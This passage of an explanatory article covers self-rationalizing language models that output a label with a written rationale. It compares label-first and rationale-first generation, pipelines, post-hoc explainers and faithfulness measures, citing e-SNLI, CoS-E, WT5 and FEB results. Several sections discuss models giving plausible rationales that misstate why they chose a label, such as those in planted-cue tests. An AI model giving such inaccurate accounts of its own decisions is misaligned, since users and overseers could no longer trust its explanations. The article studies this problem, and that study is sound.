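# Self-rationalizing models: classifiers that write an explanation along with their label

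## What are self-rationalizing models and intra-hoc explanations?

A self-rationalizing model is a language model that classifies an input and, in the same output, writes a reason for its choice in ordinary words. Neural networks make predictions through long chains of numerical operations that people can't read directly, so the field of explainable AI tries to give users something they can inspect. Developers want such explanations for debugging, for safety checks before release and for finding unintended biases. A written reason suits these purposes because people already explain things to one another in words, but it may not correctly describe what the network did.

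CoS-E is a collection of commonsense questions with human-written reasons. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The correct answer is "have fun", and the human annotator's reason was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) used the language model T5 to train a self-rationalizing model on examples like this. For this question, it produced the label "have fun", followed by the explanation "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The label is right and the explanation is fluent, but the explanation comes close to restating the answer and omits the annotator's point that a meal with friends is usually a good time.

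### Marked words and written reasons

Classification means assigning an input one label from a list. In the hamburger question, the list is the three answer choices, which change from question to question. In other tasks, the list stays the same for every input. A rationale is a reason for the label.

An extractive rationale gives that reason by marking words of the input. This can work well for a film review, where marking "dull" and "overlong" is enough for a reader to understand the label "negative". It fails for the hamburger question. Even if every word is marked, nothing in the text connects eating with friends to having fun, because that connection is everyday knowledge that the question doesn't contain.

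The same gap appears in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example of a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her, paired with the claim that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral". Marking "woman" and "mother" shows the reader which words matter but not how they are related. The annotator explained the relation in writing: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

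That sentence is a free-text rationale, a reason in the writer's own words, which may include knowledge absent from the input. Wiegreffe (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks for and with Natural Language*, notes three drawbacks of free-text explanations: they require a network that can generate text, they are hard to get faithfully from the same network that classifies, and they may contain invented material.

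Three collections of human-written rationales come up repeatedly in this research. Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI in 2018. It adds rationales to about 569,000 inference items, by Wiegreffe's count, like the one about the swing. They instructed annotators to write self-contained rationales.

CoS-E, from Rajani and colleagues (2019), adds rationales to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Version 1.0, the source of the hamburger question, has 8,560 items with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 10,962 items with five.

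ECQA (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) also explains CommonsenseQA answers, usually at more length than CoS-E. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) shows rationales from both datasets for a question about applying for a job. The CoS-E rationale is "being employed applying for job", while the ECQA rationale explains that an interview follows the application and leads to employment, and that the other options may not follow.

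### One model, two models, or a separate explainer

Wiegreffe and colleagues use a notation to distinguish the possible designs. I is the input, O is the output (the label) and R is the rationale. An arrow points from what a model receives to what it produces, so an ordinary classifier is I→O.

A self-rationalizing model (I→OR) is a single network that receives a question and its choices and produces both the label and the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this as the most common approach to free-text rationalization and cite examples going back to 2016.

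A pipeline, I→R;R→O, uses two separately trained models. The first receives the hamburger question and writes "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The second receives this sentence and the three choices, without the question, and picks a label. Because the label can't depend on anything else, researchers describe pipelines as faithful by construction. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the first model must implicitly predict a label before it can write a rationale for it. The rationale need not include whatever led to that prediction.

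A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step after the classifier has produced its label. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) gives an example. A classifier for inference items outputs a probability for each of three possible labels. A second language model then receives the item's text and those probabilities and writes a short explanation. In training, this explainer received labels chosen by human annotators, so it learned to justify people's labels. It never receives information about how the classifier arrived at its probabilities.

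Other post-hoc methods, covered in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), alter parts of the input, run the classifier again on each altered copy and compare the predictions. These methods need many more model calls than asking for a reason along with the answer.

### The word "intra-hoc" and the timing of explanations

"Intra-hoc explanation" is an uncommon term for an explanation that a self-rationalizing model generates in the same output as the label it explains. The usual terms in the literature are "self-rationalizing", "joint" or "self-explanation".

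*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines the timing of explanations for software systems in general. Let t_X be the time of the event to be explained and t_E the time of the explanation. The explanation is ante-hoc if t_E < t_X and post-hoc if t_E > t_X. The paper has no "-hoc" name for an explanation given during the event (t_E = t_X), a gap that "intra-hoc" would fill.

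For a language model, that equals sign covers two different situations. These models write their output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the event is the whole run that produces the output, any rationale in the output comes "during" it. If the event is the appearance of the label, the rationale comes either before or after it.

Existing terms don't settle which event is meant. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) uses "self-explaining" for methods that generate the explanation at the same time as the prediction, which also include some ways of scoring input words. Another survey, *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), uses "in-generation reasoning" for responses that come with rationales. But *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses "post-hoc" for a prompt that requests an answer and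 then an explanation in one output, which is what the T5 model produced for the hamburger question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses "self-explanations" for both chain-of-thought reasoning and post-hoc explanations.

The most doubtful usage is in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey that classes natural-language explanations as "intrinsic" on the grounds that they arise during the prediction and the model relies on them. A model that writes its label first can't rely on a rationale it hasn't written yet. Wiegreffe calls the distinction between inherent and post-hoc methods "muddled" and proposes judging explanations by their properties instead, which seems better. But we still need to know whether the model wrote the label or the rationale first, because the order limits which properties the rationale can have.

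### Label first or rationale first

Wiegreffe and colleagues' T5 model writes the label first ("have fun") and then the explanation. This is the label-first order, or predict-then-explain. In the rationale-first order, or explain-then-predict, the model would write something like "People usually meet friends to have a good time" before giving its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022 to get better answers by eliciting intermediate steps, is the best-known form of rationale-first generation.

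Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the two orders as probability formulas. In the notation above, with "~" for "drawn from", they are:

- Label-first: O ~ p(O | I), then R ~ p(R | I, O)
- Rationale-first: R ~ p(R | I), then O ~ p(O | I, R)

Sun lists joint models as a third group, with a single distribution p(R, O | I) over both parts. That formula is compatible with either order, since the rules of probability allow one to split it both ways:

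p(R, O | I) = p(O | I) · p(R | I, O) = p(R | I) · p(O | I, R)

A model that writes from left to right has to use one of the two splits. If it writes the label first, the label comes from p(O | I), which doesn't include R. Stopping the T5 model right after "have fun", or replacing its explanation with nonsense, wouldn't change the label. Training on rationales may have shaped the parameters that produce the label, but the rationale for this particular question didn't affect it. If the model writes the rationale first, the label is conditioned on R, so the rationale can affect the label, although the model might have chosen "have fun" whatever rationale it wrote.

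| Design | Notation | What the label is based on | Can the rationale's text affect the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rationalizing, label first | I→OR | Input | No |
| Self-rationalizing, rationale first | I→OR | Input and rationale | Yes |
| Pipeline | I→R;R→O | Rationale, plus any answer choices | Yes |
| Post-hoc explainer | I→O, then a separate step | Input | No |

The label-first model and the post-hoc explainer have the same entries in the last two columns, so it is understandable that some authors call both "post-hoc". The difference is that a label-first model writes its own explanation, which could therefore draw on the computation that produced the label, though the design doesn't guarantee that it does.

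### Plausibility and two kinds of faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Researchers measure it by asking people. Faithfulness concerns the relation between the explanation and the model, so readers can't judge it from the text alone.

Suppose a prompt contains several worked questions in which the correct answer is always listed first, followed by the hamburger question with "have fun" as the first choice. A model might pick "have fun" because of its position, then write that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Most readers would accept this reason, which is a true remark about hamburgers but a false account of why the model chose its answer. If "indigestion" had been listed first, the same model might have chosen that and written about greasy food. Sun describes tests built on this idea, including one by Turpin and colleagues (2023).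 In these tests, experimenters plant a cue in the input and, when the cue changes the answer, check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

Narang and colleagues, who built a self-rationalizing version of T5 in 2020, warned that such a model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe and colleagues adopted their model.

More recent measurements show plausibility rising while faithfulness falls. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own decision about it would change, and an edit counted as faithful if the decision did change. Larger models made faithful edits more often. Prompts that used rationales to guide the editing led to smaller edits that were closer to the evidence humans had picked out, and so more plausible, but less faithful.

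A third measure, simulatability, is how much an explanation helps a person or another model predict the explained model's output. In the notation above, it is the accuracy of IR→Ô minus the accuracy of I→Ô, where Ô is the label the model gave, right or wrong. A high score is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, the T5 explanation "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" practically contains its label, so anyone could guess the label from it, regardless of how the model chose it. Hong and Roth set a harder task, in which people and language models predict the explained model's answers to altered versions of a question.

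The word "faithfulness" covers two properties. Explanatory faithfulness is whether a rationale correctly describes what led the model to its label. Causal faithfulness is whether the label depends on the text of the rationale. Researchers use planted cues to test explanatory faithfulness. To test causal faithfulness, they change the written reasoning and observe whether the answer changes.

A rationale can have either property without the other. The T5 model writes its explanation after the label, so the explanation can't be causally faithful, though such an explanation might still correctly describe what produced the label. The opposite can happen with the earlier prompt in which the first choice is always correct, if the model writes its rationale before its answer. The position of "have fun" leads the model to write a sentence about good times with friends, and it then takes its answer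 from that sentence. If we replace the sentence with one about stomach aches, the answer becomes "indigestion". The rationale is causally faithful because the label depends on it, but it omits the order of the choices, which led the model to write about good times.

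## How does one model write a label and a rationale together?

Most self-rationalizing models write the label and rationale as a single string of text, and a program later extracts the label as the answer. How the label relates to the rationale depends on how the model generates the string, how developers trained the model and what format they asked for.

### One token at a time

At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a list of numbers, h, that represents it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare the next step to logistic regression with a very large number of outcomes. The model has a learned list of weights w_t for every token t in its vocabulary, and the probability that t comes next is

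P(next token = t) = exp(w_t · h) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

For the hamburger question, the T5 model has to produce the tokens of "have fun", then "explanation:", then the rationale. Let x be the input, o₁ … o_m the tokens of the label and r₁ … r_n the tokens of the rationale. Leaving out the word "explanation:", the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

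p(o, r | x) = ∏ᵢ p(oᵢ | x, o₍<i₎) · ∏ⱼ p(rⱼ | x, o, r₍<j₎)

Here "<i" means all the tokens before token i. The product over the label tokens is p(o | x) and the product over the rationale tokens is p(r | x, o), so this is the label-first factorization. If the rationale comes first, the full product is p(r | x) · p(o | x, r).

The label-first and rationale-first products are equal for any single joint distribution. But requesting the two orders from a real model takes two different prompts, and nothing in its training forces the products to agree. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking for the explanation before the choice changed some choices for all three models.

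Under greedy decoding, only T5's parameters and hidden states can connect the label "have fun" to the rationale. T5 uses the same parameters to write both. Its hidden states are the intermediate numbers it computes at each token, and while it writes "having fun is the only thing", it can use those for the question and the label. Information from the computation of the label can therefore reach the rationale, but the rationale can't affect the label, which T5 has already written.

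With beam search, unlike greedy decoding, the label can depend on how probable its rationale is, even though the model writes the label first. Beam search keeps several partial outputs and returns the finished one with the highest total probability. Suppose a model gives the label "have fun" a probability of 0.5 and "tasty" 0.4, but the best rationale has a probability of 0.1 after "have fun" and 0.2 after "tasty". Greedy decoding returns "have fun". Beam search, if it keeps both candidates to the end, compares 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 with 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and returns "tasty".

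### Fine-tuning on human-written rationales

The older way to build a self-rationalizing model is fine-tuning, which adjusts a network's parameters on examples of the desired output. People first have to write the rationales. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected its rationales from 6,325 crowd workers. Each worker received two sentences and the correct label, marked the words that mattered for the label, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Some workers used templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", so the researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten. The researchers graded 1,000 examples themselves and found that about 10% of the explanations were wrong, with a rate of about 20% for entailment.

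Because the workers already had the label, they wrote arguments for it rather than records of how they had reached an answer. A model that imitates them learns to write the same kind of text.

The original e-SNLI model, PredictAndExplain, has separate parts for its two outputs. A recurrent network, which reads text word by word while updating an internal state, turns the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. The model combines them into

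f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

where ⊙ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry. A classifier turns f into probabilities for the three labels, and another recurrent network writes the explanation from f. To tie the explanation to the label, Camburu and colleagues placed the label word at the start of the explanation. In training this was the correct label, and in testing it was the classifier's prediction.

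The training loss has a term for each output:

L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. The explanation term is a sum over every word, so it is much larger than the label term, and α corrects for this. Setting α to 0.6 gave the best label accuracy on held-out data.

The model's test accuracy was 83.96%, nearly the same as the 84.01% of a version that didn't write explanations. It labeled 80 of the first 100 test items correctly, but the researchers graded only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 as correct.

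The researchers also built a pipeline, ExplainThenPredict. Its best version wrote correct explanations 64.27% of the time, but its label accuracy fell to 81.71%. Comparing it with PredictAndExplain doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the researchers had tuned PredictAndExplain for label accuracy alone and only the pipeline's best version had attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on particular input words. Without attention, the pipeline wrote correct explanations 49.8% of the time.

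Another of their experiments gives more reason to doubt that the explanation accounts for the label. They trained networks on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. On the first 100 test items, the label network still got 66 labels right, because certain words in a hypothesis tend to go with certain labels ("sleeping" mostly appears in contradictions). The explanation network got fewer than 7 explanations right. So a model can often predict the label from such words, but it usually needs both sentences to write a correct explanation. A model given both sentences could still choose the label from those words and use both sentences only for the explanation, which would then be correct but wouldn't describe how the model chose the label.

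#### WT5 and the target string

T5 made the separate parts unnecessary because it treats every task as turning one text into another. A sentiment classifier, for example, receives "sentiment:" followed by a film review and writes the word "negative". *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) puts the word "explain" in front of the input and lengthens the target to "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". It adds no components and leaves the loss function and decoding procedure unchanged. The same training run can include examples without a rationale if their inputs omit "explain".

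The larger of their two models had 11 billion parameters and reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI. Crowd workers judged that 90% of its explanations supported the predicted label, compared with 78% for the human-written explanations. On CoS-E, the figures were 30% for the model and 16% for humans. The low human figure reflects how noisy CoS-E is. For example, the human rationale for answering "printer" to "What do you fill with ink to print?" is "health complications".

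Narang and colleagues then kept all the labels but only 100 of the explanations. Accuracy stayed about the same on e-SNLI and CoS-E. The model's explanations remained about as similar to human ones on CoS-E, and became less similar only gradually on e-SNLI. In another experiment, the model learned from e-SNLI's explanations and from the labels of MNLI, an inference dataset without explanations. Crowd workers accepted 82% of the explanations it wrote for MNLI.

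T5 had probably acquired most of its ability to write explanations before fine-tuning, so the human rationales mainly taught it what kind of explanation to write and when. This lowers the cost of training, but it also means that a model can write acceptable explanations after very little training on them. That training contains no information about how the model itself chooses labels.

#### The T5-Base model, step by step

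Wiegreffe and colleagues used the 220-million-parameter version, T5-Base. Their input for the hamburger question looks like this, with the question's text in place of the brackets:

```
explain cos_e question: [the question] choice: have fun choice: tasty choice: indigestion
```

The target that the model learns to produce is the correct label followed by the human rationale:

```
have fun explanation: Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time.
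```

Training maximizes the likelihood of the target, which is the same as minimizing this loss, where the stars mark text from the dataset:

L = − Σᵢ log p(o*ᵢ | x, o*₍<i₎) − Σⱼ log p(r*ⱼ | x, o*, r*₍<j₎)

In the sum over the rationale tokens, the text before each token includes the correct label o*, even for questions that the model would have got wrong. The model therefore learns to justify whatever label comes before the rationale. At test time the model writes that label itself, so if it has written "tasty", its training pushes it towards justifying "tasty".

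Unlike Camburu and colleagues' loss, this one has no α to balance the label and the rationale. The rationales in this version of CoS-E average about 13 tokens, while a label like "have fun" has only a few, so most of the terms in the loss are for rationale tokens.

The training loss has no term that rewards a rationale for accurately describing how the model chose its label, although some later training methods try to add one. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large enough model could learn to label and to imitate human rationales equally well without using the same information for both. Sharing parameters makes a connection between label and rationale possible, but experiments are needed to test whether a given model has one.

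After training, the model decodes greedily until it produces the end token or reaches 200 tokens. A program then splits the output at "explanation:". Without that word, the program can't extract the label, so Wiegreffe and colleagues counted such outputs as wrong. This affected an experiment in which they added random noise to the model's input. At high noise levels, the output for the hamburger question was "a indigestion: a indigestion:" over and over. Accuracy fell to zero, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three choices.

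Their pipeline used two copies of T5-Base, with 440 million parameters in total, but was less accurate than the self-rationalizing model. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, the pipeline got 53.47% of the labels right and the self-rationalizing model got 64.84%. Part of the reason is that the pipeline's first model never sees a label in training. When the researchers gave the pipeline's second model the self-rationalizing model's rationales instead, its accuracy rose from 53.47% to 62.00%. Those rationales may have given better reasons, or they may have merely repeated their labels, which would also make the labels easy to recover.

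### Learning from 48 examples

Few tasks will ever have as many human-written rationales as e-SNLI. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) tried training models with only 48. Their Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB) combines four existing datasets: e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE (choosing which of two sentences makes less sense) and SBIC (judging whether a post is offensive). For each dataset, they averaged results over 60 random splits, each with 48 training examples and 350 test examples, because the performance of a model trained on so little data depends heavily on which examples it gets.

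They scored the labels by accuracy and had three people rate each explanation for plausibility. The raters answered "Does the explanation justify the answer?" with "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", worth 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 points. They rated only explanations for items the model labelled correctly, so the ratings don't cover what a model writes after a wrong label.

With so few examples, the wording of the input matters a great deal. The researchers' guiding idea was to make the new task look like something the model had already learned. They tried three formats:

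- a text with two blanks to fill in, joined by "because"
- the format of the most similar task in T5's earlier training
- a plain question

The question format for ComVE looks like this, with the two sentences in place of the brackets:

```
explain what is more nonsensical? choice1: [first sentence] choice2: [second sentence]
```

In one item, the first sentence is about cleaning a stove with a cleaner and the second is about cleaning it with a mop. The desired output is "choice2 because a mop is too large to clean the stove." Removing the tags "choice1:" and "choice2:" lowered accuracy on this task from 67.3% to 50.6%, which is close to chance. Averaged over the four tasks, the fill-in format reached 54.1%, the earlier-task format 59.6% and the question format 62.8%. Some of the question format's lead over the earlier-task format may come from the model rather than the format, because the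 researchers used the question format with UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained on question answering.

They then compared larger models. The 3B column below covers models with about 3 billion parameters (T5 for e-SNLI, UnifiedQA for the rest). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was not fine-tuned but was given 28 to 45 worked examples in its prompt, each with an "Answer:" line followed by a "Reason:" line. Because of the cost, they tested it on only 18 items per split.

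| Task | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, GPT-3 | Plausibility, 3B | Plausibility, GPT-3 | Plausibility, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4 | 65.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 65.9 | 60.6 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 89.0 | 74.0 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 71.7 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | | | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

The 3B models were more accurate than GPT-3 on three of the four tasks, but GPT-3 wrote more plausible explanations on all four, though only barely on e-SNLI. Labeling and explaining are evidently different skills, even when one model does both.

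The SBIC scores are inflated because every inoffensive post in that dataset has the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive", which the models learned to repeat. For offensive posts alone, plausibility was 33.8 for the 3B model and 52.6 for GPT-3. The ECQA scores are shaky because raters of GPT-3's explanations there barely agreed beyond chance.

These figures show how hard the task was for the models of 2021 and 2022, not how well current models do it. The label-first format "[label] because [explanation]" is still interesting because people often write this way too. In the slides for *Self-Explainability for Intuitive & Controllable Interaction*, which cover this work, Marasović proposes collecting training examples automatically from ordinary sentences containing "because", such as a claim that subsidized student loans are more beneficial than unsubsidized ones because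 they don't accrue interest while the borrower is studying. The slides also list "Where do these explanations come from?" as an open question. One plausible answer is that they come from sentences like this one, in which someone defends a conclusion they already hold.

### Asking for two fields

Today a developer can usually skip the fine-tuning and ask an instruction-following model, one trained to carry out requests in ordinary language, for a label and a rationale. The usual format is JSON, a notation for data with named fields. A label-first prompt for the hamburger question might be:

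```
Choose the best answer to the question and explain your choice in one sentence.
Question: While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?
Choices: have fun, tasty, indigestion
Reply with a JSON object that has these two fields, in this order:
"label": one of the three choices
"rationale": the reason for the choice
```

A possible output is:

```
{"label": "have fun", "rationale": "Sharing a meal with friends is a common way to enjoy their company."}
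```

For the rationale-first order, the last two lines of the prompt change places and their wording changes slightly:

```
"rationale": your reasoning about the three choices
"label": the choice that follows from it
```

The output might then be:

```
{"rationale": "People share meals with friends to enjoy their company, and nobody eats in order to get indigestion.", "label": "have fun"}
```

The order of the JSON fields determines what text the model has when it writes the label, though it makes no difference to a program that reads the output. In the label-first output, the model has only the prompt when it writes "have fun". In the rationale-first output, it also has its own sentence about enjoying company, which already points to one choice and rules out another. These two orders correspond to the two factorizations, so the developer picks a factorization by ordering the fields.

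Whether the label or the rationale comes first is a choice because these models are autoregressive, so they write from left to right and can't revise what they have written. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with masked diffusion language models, which start with an entirely blank output and first fill in the tokens they are most confident about, wherever they appear. The researchers gave one such model, LLaDA, arithmetic problems and asked for the answer before the reasoning. LLaDA filled in the answer to a simple sum after about 10 of its 256 steps. It took about 63 steps for a harder formula with a multiplication, so it could work out parts of the reasoning first even though they came later in the text. When the researchers forced it to work from left to right, it filled in the harder answer after about 12 steps. Autoregressive models always work in that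 order, and the one the researchers tested lost up to 67% of its accuracy when the answer had to come first.

#### How the order can change unnoticed

Developers often choose the order unintentionally. In an example from Fang and colleagues' guide for social scientists, a model scores how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2. When allowed to answer freely, the model wrote a numbered analysis and then the score. Fang and colleagues then made the score easier to extract by supplying a schema, a formal description of the required fields, with the score first and "The reasoning to justify the score" second. This also turned a rationale-first output into a label-first one. Their code stores the scores and the reasons separately, so someone who opened only the stored results couldn't tell which came first.

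Schemas are popular because they make parsing reliable. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), models that answered questions about images produced more unreadable outputs when the rationale came first. One model sometimes wrote "None of the options provided" instead of choosing an option. Fine-tuning removed most of these errors, but a schema can prevent them without any training. The software blocks every token that would break the required format, so the label has to be one of the allowed choices, though it can still be the wrong one. According to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), the only remaining failures occur when the model runs out of tokens before the label or the text exceeds the length it can handle.

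The software may also reorder the fields. A post on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that outputs follow the order of the schema, and Google's as saying that its Gemini interface sorts fields alphabetically by default. In another thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer wanted Gemini to fill in "reasoning" before "primary_categories", so that the categories would benefit from the reasoning, but the model filled in the categories first. When the developer renamed "reasoning" to "explanation", which comes earlier alphabetically than "primary_categories", the model wrote the explanation first.

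If an interface sorts a schema's fields alphabetically, the model writes "label" before "rationale", whatever order the developer put them in. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced that the API now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Anyone using older results from a system that sorts fields this way should check the raw outputs before assuming that the rationale came first.

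#### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models complicate this, because they write a long stretch of working, or trace, before the answer that the user asked for. If t is the trace, the probability of a label-first output becomes

p(t, o, r | x) = p(t | x) · p(o | x, t) · p(r | x, t, o)

The label still can't depend on the rationale field r, but it can depend on the trace. The output then has two texts that might count as the model's reason, one before the label and one after it, and they may disagree. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the faithfulness of reasoning models, therefore splits each output into the trace between its special markers, the final answer, and any remaining explanatory prose. Researchers who report only "the model's explanation" should specify whether they mean the trace or the prose, because only the trace could have influenced the label.

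## How does such a rationale differ from an explanation written afterwards?

A rationale written along with its label differs from an explanation that a developer obtains later mainly in what information is available to the explainer and whether producing the explanation can change the label. Timing alone doesn't distinguish them, because a label-first rationale also comes after its label.

### Other ways to explain "have fun"

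Suppose a model has answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and someone wants to know why. Feature attribution gives each word of the question a score for how much it influenced that answer. The simplest version, saliency, uses a gradient:

saliency of word i = ‖∂s / ∂xᵢ‖

Here s is the model's score for "have fun", xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i, and the bars measure the size of the result. A large value means a slight change to the word's numbers would change the score a lot. A related method, Input×Gradient, also takes the size of xᵢ into account. Both methods need access to the network's parameters and one extra backward pass through the network. Without that access, developers have to alter the input and rerun the model many times. None of these methods can change the label.

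Attribution draws on the network's own computation, but like an extractive rationale, it can't add the everyday knowledge that the question leaves out.

A separate explainer can put that knowledge into words. But if it is a different network that receives only the question and the label, it generates a justification for "have fun" without any information about how the classifier chose that answer.

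The explainer can also be the same model, given a second prompt that contains the answer. *Self-AMPLIFY* (2024) uses such prompts to produce worked examples for later questions. Its prompts contain the dataset's correct answer, so if the model would have got an item wrong, the explanation justifies a label it wouldn't have chosen. Explaining the model's own decision requires a prompt that contains the label it chose.

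If a second prompt repeats the original prompt and label word for word and then adds "Why?", the explanation can draw on the same information as a rationale written straight after the label. Most current language models compute each token's hidden states from that token and the ones before it, so they recompute essentially the same hidden states for the repeated text. Waiting until the second prompt to ask also keeps the request from altering the label, which can happen when the request is part of the original prompt.

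| Method | What the explainer can use | Can producing the explanation change the label? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rationale, label first | Question, label and their hidden states | Its text can't, but the request or the training can | More output tokens |
| Joint rationale, rationale first | Question and its hidden states, but no written label | Yes | More output tokens before the label |
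| Feature attribution | Gradients, or answers to altered inputs | No | A backward pass, or many reruns |
| Separate explainer | Question and label | No | A second model, often trained on human rationales |
| Second prompt to the same model | Question, label and recomputed hidden states | No | A second call |
| Pipeline | Question only | Yes | Two trained models |

### What a pipeline loses

A pipeline is the only one of these designs in which the label has to come from the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this guarantee came with lower accuracy. Their pipeline scored about 11 points below their self-rationalizing model on CoS-E 1.0, and it was also less accurate on e-SNLI (89.11% against 90.81%) and CoS-E 1.11 (45.45% against 55.61%).

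The pipeline's first model may write poor rationales, or its second model may need the question as well as the rationale. To test the first possibility, the researchers trained a label predictor on human rationales alone (R→O) and then gave it rationales from three sources. The upper half of this table shows the predictor's accuracy, and the lower half shows a quality score.

| Measure and source of rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
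|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from rationale alone: human | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Accuracy from rationale alone: joint model | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Accuracy from rationale alone: pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Quality score: human | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| Quality score: joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Quality score: pipeline | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

The joint model's rationales point to the correct label more often than the pipeline's do. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a rationale should depend on the label as well as the input. If people had annotated the same sentences for several tasks, a model that received only the sentence would write the same rationale for every task. The pipeline's first model has to predict which label to justify. This matters little on e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples for only three labels, but CoS-E 1.0 has 6,387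 different answer options and only 7,610 training questions.

#### The rationale quality score

The quality score compares two label predictors, one that receives the input and a rationale and one that receives the input alone:

quality = accuracy(IR→O) − accuracy(I→O)

On CoS-E 1.0, the predictor was right 69.16% of the time with only the question and 90.42% with a human rationale added. The score is the difference, so human rationales score 21.26. The formula resembles simulatability, but the predictor has to match the correct label instead of the explained model's label. Wiegreffe and colleagues made this change because their noise experiments produced outputs too broken to simulate. One of the researchers judged 60 items by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5%.

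All the generated rationales have negative scores, so a predictor did worse with them than without them. The researchers point out that the score can't distinguish a poor rationale from a clear argument for a wrong label.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how much the wrong labels lower the score. On CoS-E 1.11, the joint model chose the correct label 55.61% of the time and the question-only predictor 61.75%. If every joint rationale led the reader to the joint model's own label, the score would be 55.61 − 61.75 = −6.14, almost exactly the measured −6.06. The same calculation gives −4.32 on CoS-E 1.0, where the measured score is −6.21, and −0.14 on e-SNLI, where it is −0.86. Wrong labels could therefore account for most of the negative score on both versions of CoS-E. A rationale that accurately conveys a mistaken decision lowers the score, so the score is a poor guide to faithfulness.

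#### The sufficiency assumption

Pipelines also rely on the sufficiency assumption, that the rationale contains enough information to predict the label without the rest of the input. This is reasonable when the rationale consists of marked words, since a person can often label a film review from "dull" and "overlong". It is less reasonable for a written explanation such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The annotator wrote that sentence to go with the question, which the pipeline's second model never receives.

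Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the assumption by giving human rationales to two predictors, one of which also received the input. Because humans wrote the rationales, bad generated ones couldn't distort the comparison.

| Dataset | Rationale alone | Input and rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 98.72 | +1.05 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.84 | 90.42 | +5.58 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.63 | 80.84 | +12.21 |

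The difference is small on e-SNLI, probably because its annotators were told to write self-contained rationales. On CoS-E, the second model does much worse without the question, even when a person wrote the rationale. These models are small by current standards. A stronger second model would still have to guess the question, though it might guess correctly more often.

Wiegreffe and colleagues mention two earlier designs that avoid part of the problem. Latcinnik and Berant (2020) gave the second model the question as well as the rationale. This restores the missing information but lets the model ignore the rationale, so they limited the model's complexity to make this less likely. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) generated an explanation for every possible label before choosing one. The first model then doesn't have to predict which label to explain, but the method is practical only when all items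 share the same small set of labels.

### Connecting a separate explainer to the classifier

Passing the classifier's hidden state to the explainer is a middle way between a joint model and an unconnected explainer. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* compares this design with one in which the explainer receives only text and probabilities. The task was to predict how each of four annotators had labeled inference items and what reasons they gave.

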